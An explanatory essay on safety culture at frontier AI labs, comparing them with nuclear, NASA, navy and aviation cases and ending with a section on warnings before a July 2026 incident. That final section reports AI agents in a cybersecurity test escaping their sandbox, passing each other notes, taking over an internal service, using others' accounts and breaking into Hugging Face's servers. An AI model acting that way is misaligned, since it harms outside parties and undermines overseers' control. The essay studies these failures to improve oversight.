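# Safety culture at AI labs: doubt, dissent and the treatment of people who raise alarms

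## What safety culture is, and why fast progress strains it

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight an organization gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as output or a deadline. The term comes from nuclear power and has spread to railways, aviation and other hazardous industries. Safety culture now matters at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because their staff are usually the first people in a position to notice that a system has become dangerous. Their managers then decide what happens to the system and to the person who objected.

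### From Chernobyl to a definition

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. That August, Soviet experts presented their account of the accident at a meeting in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote up the findings in IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which used the term "safety culture" for the first time. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) updated the group's account after new information came out. It moved much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design but kept the criticism of safety culture.

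For some years people used the term without agreeing on what it meant. INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually called INSAG-4. Roughly, an organization has a safety culture when its character and the attitudes of its people ensure that safety issues come first and get the attention their importance deserves. The definition covers attention but not results, so a plant could run for years without an accident and still fall short of it. It did not end the disagreement over the term. RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, lists several rival definitions in *What is safety culture?* The plainest is "The way we do things around here", from the Confederation of British Industry in 1990.

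INSAG insisted that good written procedures are not enough if staff carry them out mechanically. A bakery, for example, may have a written policy that staff unplug the bread slicer before they clear a jam. On a busy Saturday morning, the quickest way to clear a jam is to poke at it with a wooden spoon while the blades run. An inspector can't learn the bakery's safety culture from the policy, because the culture is what people do at such moments: whether experienced staff unplug the slicer or use the spoon, and whether the manager thanks or scolds a new assistant who stops the machine and keeps customers waiting.

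One of the IAEA group's questions for judging a nuclear plant is of this kind: do staff follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods are available? The group expected every organization to answer such questions with "But this is what we do already", so it asked for visible signs. Managers should not reward high output at the expense of safety, or punish mistakes in a way that teaches people to hide them. Before a task that affects safety, staff should ask themselves whether they understand it, what is unusual about it and what could go wrong. Research on high-reliability organizations, which have far fewer serious accidents than their hazardous operations would suggest, covers many of the same habits.

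### Some terms from AI

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Frontier labs use AI agents heavily in their own work. An agent is a model that can use tools to take many steps towards a goal by itself. For example, it can write code, run it, look at the result and try again, and it may hand parts of the job to other agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May.

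An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluators usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents' actions from affecting real systems. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has published a sandboxing toolkit, which it announced in August 2025. Sandboxes can fail, as one did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

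Monitoring means watching what a model does while it works, so that a person or another program can step in. Monitors can also read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes during a task. In May 2026 AISI announced a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, including how today's methods could degrade.

### How fast the systems change

INSAG was writing about reactors, which stay much the same for decades. Operators have time to learn a reactor's quirks, and an inspection from last year is still fairly accurate. AI models change faster, and there are now rough measurements of how fast.

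The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff pay skilled people to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each one takes. They have a model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's "time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled newcomer to the project two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are. When the model succeeds, it typically finishes several times faster than a person.

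METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the best models' horizon had a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Estimates from 2026 are shorter. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) used METR's data to estimate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with the newest model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, included. Both AISI figures are for the stricter horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In June Anthropic also put the doubling time at roughly four months, giving as examples tasks of four minutes in March 2024, about an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that.

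These two estimates are not really independent, since both rely on METR's measurements. AISI's own tests are a better check. Using a separate set of cybersecurity tasks, AISI researchers estimated in February 2026 that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months; three months earlier, they had estimated 8 months. Two models released after the February estimate, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted.

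Since 8 May 2026 METR had warned on its public chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The best models were solving nearly all of them, and tasks that a model almost always completes show little about its limits. METR (2026) had already reported in a March note that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis; correcting one modelling mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. AISI had the same problem. Only six of its tasks took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

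Although METR added much longer tasks in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially while models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. For example, METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. So for now, people still have to invent the tests that a safety review depends on.

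The doubling time looks more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is one pseudonymous reanalysis, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger human testers took the harder tasks, which could bias the results.

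### What a review misses

If a lab reviews its safeguards every *t* months and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) between reviews. With a doubling time of four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, between quarterly reviews and 2^(12/4), or 8, between annual ones.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
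|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

If the best model has a two-hour horizon at a review in January, the best model in April would have a horizon of well over three hours, and the best model the following January would have one of 16 hours. By the next annual review, staff would be working with a stronger system than the one the last review described. This would still be true if the four-month doubling time were off by 10%, because the horizon would grow by a factor of between 6.6 and 10 in a year.

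The growth comes in steps, as labs finish new models, and a review of one fixed model does not become outdated while that model stays the same. But a model can change without a change of name. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, released under the same product name, and found that in 3 of 10 attempts it completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before.

Anthropic, for example, had set itself a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It planned to have made its models harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything that happened inside its own AI development. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and invited METR to check. METR spent 11 weeks on the work and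 published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its best guess was that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, though the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

That does not show that the August statement was wrong when Anthropic made it. The lower part of METR's range falls short of the line, and the models had since changed. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training one internal model in August and September and another in September and October. The August report may have been right about the models its writers knew, but anyone who relied on it in late October was using a description of older models.

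### What task length leaves out

How dangerous a model is depends largely on what it can reach, what it is inclined to do, who is using it and how good the safeguards are, so task length is not itself a measure of danger. A short task can do more harm than a long one in a sealed sandbox if the model has a password to a sensitive system. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. AISI similarly noted that its cyber results leave open how well the models would do against defended, real-world systems.

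In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam goes further, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations from METR's chart imply, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, the factor of 8 overstates how much more useful work a model can do after a year. A lab would still be rash to plan its safety reviews around his figures, because a review has to allow for what a model does unusually well, and an average over ordinary work can hide that.

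Longer tasks make oversight harder because they leave people with more to check. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if staff cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and it has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change. When the company tested this reviewer on past incidents at its claude.ai service, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. This is an improvement, since engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the rest.

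### Competition, hiring and secrecy

INSAG wanted every operator of a nuclear plant to state plainly that safety overrides production and project schedules when they conflict. Competition makes that promise hard for a frontier lab to keep, and fast progress makes it harder. If a lab holds a model back for three months while its rivals carry on, the horizon of the field's best systems will, at the four-month doubling rate, be 1.7 times as long by the time the model is released. This is one reason a company might ask all labs to slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did so in September 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. After METR's assessment came out, critics accused Anthropic of contradicting itself by speeding up what it had warned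 about.

Rapid hiring also strains safety culture. The IAEA group asked for enough experienced staff to carry out safety duties "without undue haste or pressure". If a lab doubles its workforce in a year and nobody leaves, half its staff will have been there for less than a year. The new staff may be excellent engineers, but they will not know which odd results colleagues have already investigated and which ones everybody learned to ignore. It is hard to say how much this has hurt safety work at AI labs, because the argument is based on nuclear plants, not data from AI companies.

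AI agents may also reduce this kind of shared knowledge. One employee quoted by Anthropic says colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, which created "a little mutual awareness", and that each request that now goes to Claude is a lost chance to collaborate. Another says that when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are two remarks, not survey results, but they are relevant to safety culture because INSAG's list of questions for staff starts with whether they understand the task.

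Some hazards are known only to insiders. The public had never used the internal models behind the speed-up at Anthropic. METR saw a good deal of evidence about them, though Anthropic turned down a small number of its requests for data. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published version. METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, but left METR free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

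That second reason is at least partly about safety, and it may be a good one. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders cannot weigh those interpretations themselves. An employee who has seen the evidence and thinks both METR and the company have misread it could not show outsiders why without revealing what the company wants to keep confidential.

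## What nuclear power, aviation, spaceflight and the navy learned

Researchers have studied safety in hazardous organizations in two ways. Some looked for organizations that would be expected to have frequent accidents but did not, and observed how their staff worked. Others studied disasters to learn why capable people had tolerated the warning signs. Both groups recommend many of the same habits, but they disagree about how much protection they can give.

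### Organizations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying what became known as high-reliability organizations. Their cases included flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The carriers were the most surprising case. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) points out that air traffic controllers and electricity companies rely on careful selection, long training and stable teams. The Navy replaces half of a carrier's officers every year and still gets good results from a young and mostly inexperienced crew.

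Constant checking is part of the explanation. When an aircraft lands on a carrier, its hook catches a cable on the deck, and separate teams have to set each of four braking engines by hand for the aircraft's weight. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can pull the hook out, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen in on the settings, and crew in two other places repeat them. By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had recorded 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, without losing an aircraft to a recorded setting error. Experienced crew estimated that the whole fleet had six or seven serious errors in twenty years.

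Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has the authority, and the duty, to suspend flight operations immediately if something looks dangerous. Superiors may criticize the decision afterwards, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. Although the ship has a steep formal hierarchy, officers settle the next day's flying largely by arguing it out between units, and go to a superior only when they are stuck.

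Rochlin and colleagues saw high turnover cause confusion, but they also credited it with keeping people alert, because almost everyone on board is teaching one job while learning another, and newcomers question routines that experienced crew then have to defend. But this depends on a lot of practice at sea. After a refit, a crew spends many weeks handling single aircraft before it attempts a crowded deck. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

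Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley project early on, and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed this kind of research into five principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (2007):

- Preoccupation with failure: staff treat a small lapse as a possible symptom of a fault in the whole system. In practice they report errors and study near misses, meaning accidents that almost happened.
- Reluctance to simplify: when an event looks familiar, staff take that as a reason to look harder, since the resemblance may be superficial. They ask people with different backgrounds and doubts to examine it.
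- Sensitivity to operations: people watch what is happening now, which may differ from the plan. The running radio talk during a carrier landing serves this purpose, and experienced crew notice at once when something in it does not fit.
- Commitment to resilience: the organization prepares to recover from failures it did not foresee. Units on a carrier normally work below capacity so that one can take over when another fails.
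- Deference to expertise: in an emergency, decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. In routine work the hierarchy decides as usual.

Weick and Sutcliffe use a fire in New Mexico to show what happens without these habits. In May 2000, National Park Service staff planned to burn 300 acres near Los Alamos to clear dangerous undergrowth. The man in charge had rated the burn's complexity using a scale of 1, 2 and 3 that he found online. The correct scale used 1, 3 and 5, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed that the wrong one was on the internet. On the correct scale, his answers would have made the burn moderately to highly complex, and he was not qualified to run a highly complex one. He also made the ratings weeks in advance, and nobody revised them on the day.

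Several small warnings about the fire followed. One edge would not go out, and an exhausted crew had to leave around midnight. At three in the morning the man in charge asked for twenty fresh firefighters, and the dispatcher told him to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven. High winds later drove the fire into Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes. People had responded weakly to each weak warning. A lab makes much the same mistake if it rates a model's danger once and does not look again when the model's behaviour surprises the staff.

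It is harder to show that these habits cause good safety records. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, acknowledges that most of the research picks organizations because they are, or should be, reliable, so it can't show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. Observers may also mistake an obsolete habit for a safeguard. Roberts retells an army story, probably apocryphal, about a gun crew in which one man always stood to the side with his fist out, a habit left over from when someone had to hold the horses. Nobody knew the reason until a veteran of the First World War explained it.

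The Berkeley group also studied parts of organizations, and a well-run part can belong to a troubled organization. Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns Diablo Canyon, also owned the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010. Roberts lists that explosion among failures of reliability. So the fact that an AI lab's evaluation team is careful is weak evidence that their colleagues run training carefully.

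### How damaged O-rings became acceptable

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Deviance is normalized when people come to accept a departure from the expected because it has not yet caused a disaster. She was writing about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

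The cause was a failed joint in one of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. The boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint were supposed to keep the burning gas inside. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported that June, blamed managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters. The managers first failed to recognize the faulty design as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

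This took almost a decade. In tests in 1977, pressure opened a gap in the joint instead of closing it, and some NASA engineers called for a redesign. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas ate into an O-ring. The next year NASA stopped counting the second ring in each joint as a dependable backup but kept flying the same design. When erosion returned in early 1984, engineers estimated how deep it could go, found in tests that a ring with a slightly deeper cut would still seal, and concluded that they had a safety margin. They now accepted erosion up to a certain depth, though any erosion had once been a sign that the design was not working.

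In January 1985 a shuttle flew after an unusually cold spell, and gas got past the first O-ring in two joints. Thiokol's engineers suspected the cold, because cold rubber is slow to spring back and fill a gap. On a flight that April, the first ring in another joint failed to seal and the second began to erode. NASA then imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped further flights until engineers had dealt with the problem. A manager waived it for each flight that followed.

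Vaughan found a repeating pattern in this record. When a sign of danger appeared, engineers officially acknowledged it, studied it and gave reasons for accepting the risk. If the shuttle then returned safely, that counted at the next review as evidence that they had been right to accept the risk.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather on the way, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA managers. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the joints on the cold flight a year earlier. The NASA managers attacked the argument, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk among themselves. While they talked, one of them told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When they rejoined the call, they recommended a launch.

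The commission found that the more senior NASA managers who made the final decision did not know about the recent history of the O-rings, Thiokol's original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts.

The engineers also had stronger evidence than they presented. They discussed only the flights on which the rings were damaged, and because some of those flights had been warm, temperature did not seem to matter much. When the commission looked at every launch, it found damage on only 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, and on all of the colder ones.

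Vaughan argued that the managers believed the launch was safe and followed NASA's procedures, but that years of accepting damage had changed what those procedures required. Engineers now had to prove that a launch was dangerous, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, contrast this with the "amoral calculator" theory, in which managers break a safety rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, put more emphasis on the pressure at both NASA and Thiokol.

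The two explanations call for different remedies. Penalties might deter a manager who knowingly takes a chance, but they will do little to deter one who believes the system is safe. The second manager needs a rule, set before the launch, about what evidence would justify going ahead.

### The photographs of Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA lost another shuttle. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damage, and all seven astronauts died.

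Foam had a history much like that of the O-rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA*, a chapter of its 2003 report, recounts that early engineers were extremely worried about foam hitting the shuttle. Parts of the shuttle's heat protection were so delicate that lightly pressing a thumbnail against them left a mark. But shuttles kept coming back with foam damage, and the board's *History As Cause* (2003) concluded that foam may have come off on every mission. By the time foam struck Columbia, NASA managers largely saw such damage as a repair job between flights. They called the strike "almost in-family", meaning that it resembled problems they had already analysed and understood.

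Engineers who studied the launch film could not tell how badly the foam had damaged the wing, and some wanted the military to photograph it in orbit. The board counted three separate requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities that might have revealed the damage. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, ended the effort after she could not find anyone with a formal requirement for the pictures. The engineers then had to show that the wing was unsafe without the photographs that could have shown it. One of them, Rodney Rocha, drafted but never sent an email reminding colleagues of the NASA posters that read "If it's not safe, say so".

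Furniss reported that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress before the report came out that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. The board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been very difficult but feasible if NASA had understood the damage early enough. It concluded that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam. It also criticized habits such as relying on past success instead of testing why something was not working as designed.

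When Columbia was lost, NASA already had the findings on Challenger, and Vaughan's book had been out for nearly seven years. Many people at AI labs know these stories too, which may help, but the loss of Columbia is a reason not to count on it.

### Why work moves towards the edge

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation for this kind of drift in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured everyday work as taking place inside three boundaries. An organization that crosses the first goes bankrupt, one that crosses the second gives its staff more work than they can bear, and one that crosses the third has accidents. Managers try to save money, which moves work away from the first boundary, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from the second. Both efforts tend to push work towards the third.

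People can weaken safety protections without being careless. Bakers who clear a jammed slicer with a wooden spoon save the shop time and themselves trouble. They know at once if they are too slow, but they can't tell how close they came to an injury. Rasmussen thought this problem was worse in systems with several layers of protection, where breaking one rule usually has no visible effect because the other layers still hold. Someone who weakens one layer may not know that colleagues have already weakened the rest.

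He did not expect much from safety campaigns, because the pressures return when the campaign ends. He wanted organizations to make the boundary visible and to let staff practise recovering when they get near it. In a lab, for example, a record of who has switched off which monitor would show each team how many layers were still working.

### Whether accidents are inevitable

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, thought some systems would have serious accidents however good their culture was. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he singled out systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, with little time to stop and think.

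His model case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings. The operators believed there was too much water in the system when there was too little, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Their training had covered the faults they expected, but not this combination.

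Perrow also argued that such systems need contradictory kinds of management, and he did not think an organization could provide both. Because the systems are complex, the people closest to them need freedom to investigate and improvise. But the systems are also tightly coupled, which leaves no time for that, so everyone has to follow central instructions exactly.

The carriers are the best reply to this part of his argument, because their crews seem to manage both. They follow drilled routines and a strict chain of command most of the time, and shift authority to whoever is best placed to act when events move too fast for that. But AI developers are in this respect more like the operators at Three Mile Island, who could not see inside the reactor, than like a carrier crew, who can see an aircraft coming in badly.

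The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long list of close calls, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the optimists. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters believing war had begun. An officer had to drive onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them.

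Sagan also showed that a safeguard can add to the danger. The US Air Force kept a bomber with nuclear weapons flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if the radar suddenly went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, the crash could have looked like an attack. He also found that military organizations often learned little from close calls, because people had careers and reputations to protect.

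La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had tried to explain how some of these organizations did so well, and had never claimed that they could not fail. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether safeguards or luck prevented a catastrophe. Sagan's close calls are consistent with either explanation, as is a record without a catastrophe. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it does not predict how often accidents should happen.

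Perrow's more useful point for AI is that an organization can make the system itself less dangerous. Kroll and colleagues similarly prefer removing a hazard to managing it, and stress that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended. An AI lab has more freedom to change its system than the operator of a finished reactor. It can slow agents down, keep them apart or deny them passwords, which gives people time to notice a mistake before it spreads. Each of these steps makes the agents less useful, so the pressures Rasmussen describes apply to these steps too.

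### What injury statistics can show

Researchers have also studied safety climate, the view that staff share of how much their organization values safety, in ordinary workplaces. They measure it with questionnaires and compare the answers with injury records. *Workplace Safety* (2009), by Michael Christian and colleagues, combined many such studies. Groups with a better shared climate had fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of about −0.39. For one person's own view of the climate, the correlation was only about −0.14. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in accidents and injuries that each accounts for, roughly 15% for shared climate and 2% for an individual's view.

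Even the larger correlation does not prove that a good safety climate prevents injuries. Jeremy Beus and colleagues, in *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), found that past injuries predicted an organization's climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. The correlation probably exists partly because people who have seen colleagues get hurt rate their employer lower.

A low injury rate also doesn't necessarily mean a low risk of disaster. Falls and cut fingers are common and have simple causes, while an explosion may happen only when several hidden faults coincide. On 20 April 2010, managers were visiting the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. The well blew out that night, killing eleven men.

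Counting disasters does not work well either, because there are too few of them. Before Challenger's last flight, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. If every flight has the same chance *p* of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^24. With *p* at 10%, that is about 8%, so the record could not rule out a disaster rate of one flight in ten. A lab with two dozen uneventful model releases would be in the same position, or a worse one if each model is more capable than the last.

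### Which lessons carry over to AI labs

By 2023 people writing about AI safety were applying high-reliability research to AI labs. Some labs hoped to use each generation of models to help make the next one safe. Critics of this plan pointed out that it only works if a lab can stop at any stage, possibly for a long time. Someone has to notice the problem while the rest of the company is trying to move ahead. Once work stops, idle teams will press to resume, and researchers who disagree with the pause can take their knowledge to a rival. The critics wanted labs to start changing their culture early because the change would probably take years. Roberts's history supports them on this point, since it had taken many years in all three of the original cases to reach the performance that the Berkeley group observed.

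Barkett and colleagues make the most direct case that AI labs are already drifting. They describe four mechanisms of drift: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, information that does not reach decision-makers, and oversight that loses its independence. They also cite a review of 33 studies from the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries, which found normalization of deviance in every one.

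Their evidence about AI labs is thinner. One of their claims is that people who urge caution at labs now carry the burden of proof, as engineers did at NASA. But the works they cite for this include a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race and a 2014 book, neither of which is based on observations of today's labs. They concede that what they see is also consistent with organizations learning under difficult conditions. They suggest that a lab is probably learning if its safety policy changes when new safety evidence appears, and that standards are probably slipping if the policy loosens when a competitor moves.

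Their comparison is also conceptually difficult because AI has few settled standards to depart from, and whatever the leading companies do can become the standard. NASA had a written expectation about its O-rings, so later readers can see when people departed from it. Staff at AI labs can get around the lack of standards by writing down, before a test, what result they expect and what result would make them stop. They can then compare the outcome with what they wrote.

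Some practices carry over more easily than others:

| Practice | What makes it work elsewhere | Prospects at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins, such as five miles between aircraft | A known danger that staff can measure | Poor for most dangers, since there is no agreed way to measure how close a model is to causing harm |
| Drilled procedures | Equipment that stays the same long enough to practise on | Good for responding to incidents, weaker for testing a new kind of model |
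| Several people checking a critical setting | Agreement on what the right setting is | Good for passwords and sandboxes, weaker for predicting a model's behaviour |
| Studying near misses | Staff who are willing to report them | Good, especially where people do not yet know how a system can fail |
| Letting junior staff stop work | Stops that are quick and cheap to reverse | Good for a single test, harder for a large training run or a release |

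Safety depends less on stable technology than one might think. Within about a decade after 1946, American carriers switched to jets and angled decks, and crews had to relearn how to launch, land and park aircraft. They learned most of this at sea, with little in writing. But the Navy could practise a new landing routine with one aircraft at a time. A lab can do something similar by giving a new model limited access and expanding it gradually. This works only if the model will later behave as it did in early trials, which is a much less safe assumption about an AI model than about a jet.

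Chip design may be a closer model for AI labs than aircraft carrier operations. A chip company also builds something new each time, and a serious mistake can ruin the company. Chip companies often have a separate team, sometimes larger than the design team, to find faults before production. This approach doesn't need decades of experience with one machine, but it does need people who know what a fault looks like, and for AI systems that knowledge is still incomplete.

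Regulation is harder to replace. Regulators can shut down nuclear plants and ground airlines, but Barkett and colleagues observe that AI labs mostly write, run and enforce their own safety policies. Having a regulator doesn't guarantee safety, though. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification work on the 737 MAX for the Federal Aviation Administration, and a congressional investigation found that the agency's managers had overruled their own engineers. The aircraft had a system that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing had pointed to the system's good record on a military tanker, although it worked differently on the 737 MAX.

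Outside auditors could do part of a regulator's job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that they check whether a lab's staff actively look for hidden faults, as well as whether it has written policies. The check on staff matters because a lab can buy or copy a policy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly recommends that AI safety researchers adopt the preoccupation with failure described in high-reliability research. Individual researchers can do that on their own, but they cannot give themselves the right to delay a release.

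The software industry offers one example of how an organization can grant that right. Large internet companies employ site reliability engineers, who keep services running while other teams change them. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept. If a service is supposed to be available 99.9% of the time, its budget for a 30-day month is about 43 minutes of downtime. Once the team has used that up, it delays new features. Kroll and colleagues note that executives can often overrule the delay, but the custom is to make doing so difficult and to require a written review afterwards.

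An error budget suits failures that a company can tolerate occasionally, but no number of disasters is acceptable. A lab could still copy the practice of agreeing in advance when work will stop. Its managers might decide that an unexplained escape from a sandbox will halt a training run until someone has explained it. The engineer who finds the escape would then not have to argue for a halt under deadline pressure. Kroll and colleagues think such agreements matter more than inviting criticism. Experiments with official devil's advocates have found little effect when colleagues see the dissent as a formality, and Thiokol's engineers had been free to object.

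## The warnings that preceded the Hugging Face breach

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In the seven weeks before the breach, OpenAI staff had caught agents breaking their restrictions three times. Each time, the work carried on or soon restarted. The New York Times reported that two employees had also told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly.

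Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. On 26 August the company published a technical report, and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a separate study of how the agents behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages.

### From May to September

The breach grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or each other, but they did both through an internal service that supplied them with software.

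The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. Reuters reported the wider probing of Hugging Face in May, in an article that The Straits Times also ran, under the title *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs start leaving each other notes on the internal service. On 13 May agents also begin probing Hugging Face, using other people's accounts. |
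| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. An OpenAI team sees an agent using the notes, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run take control of the service. After an alert, on-call staff trace the activity to the test and advise that it need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks the service out. Responders discover the takeover and shut the service down. |
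| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. Within a day, agents are again exchanging notes and reaching the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack. |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It tells Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs. |
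| 29 September | The New York Times reports the two employees' warning. |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*. The company said the only customer content the agents reached was a set of solutions to ExploitGym tasks.

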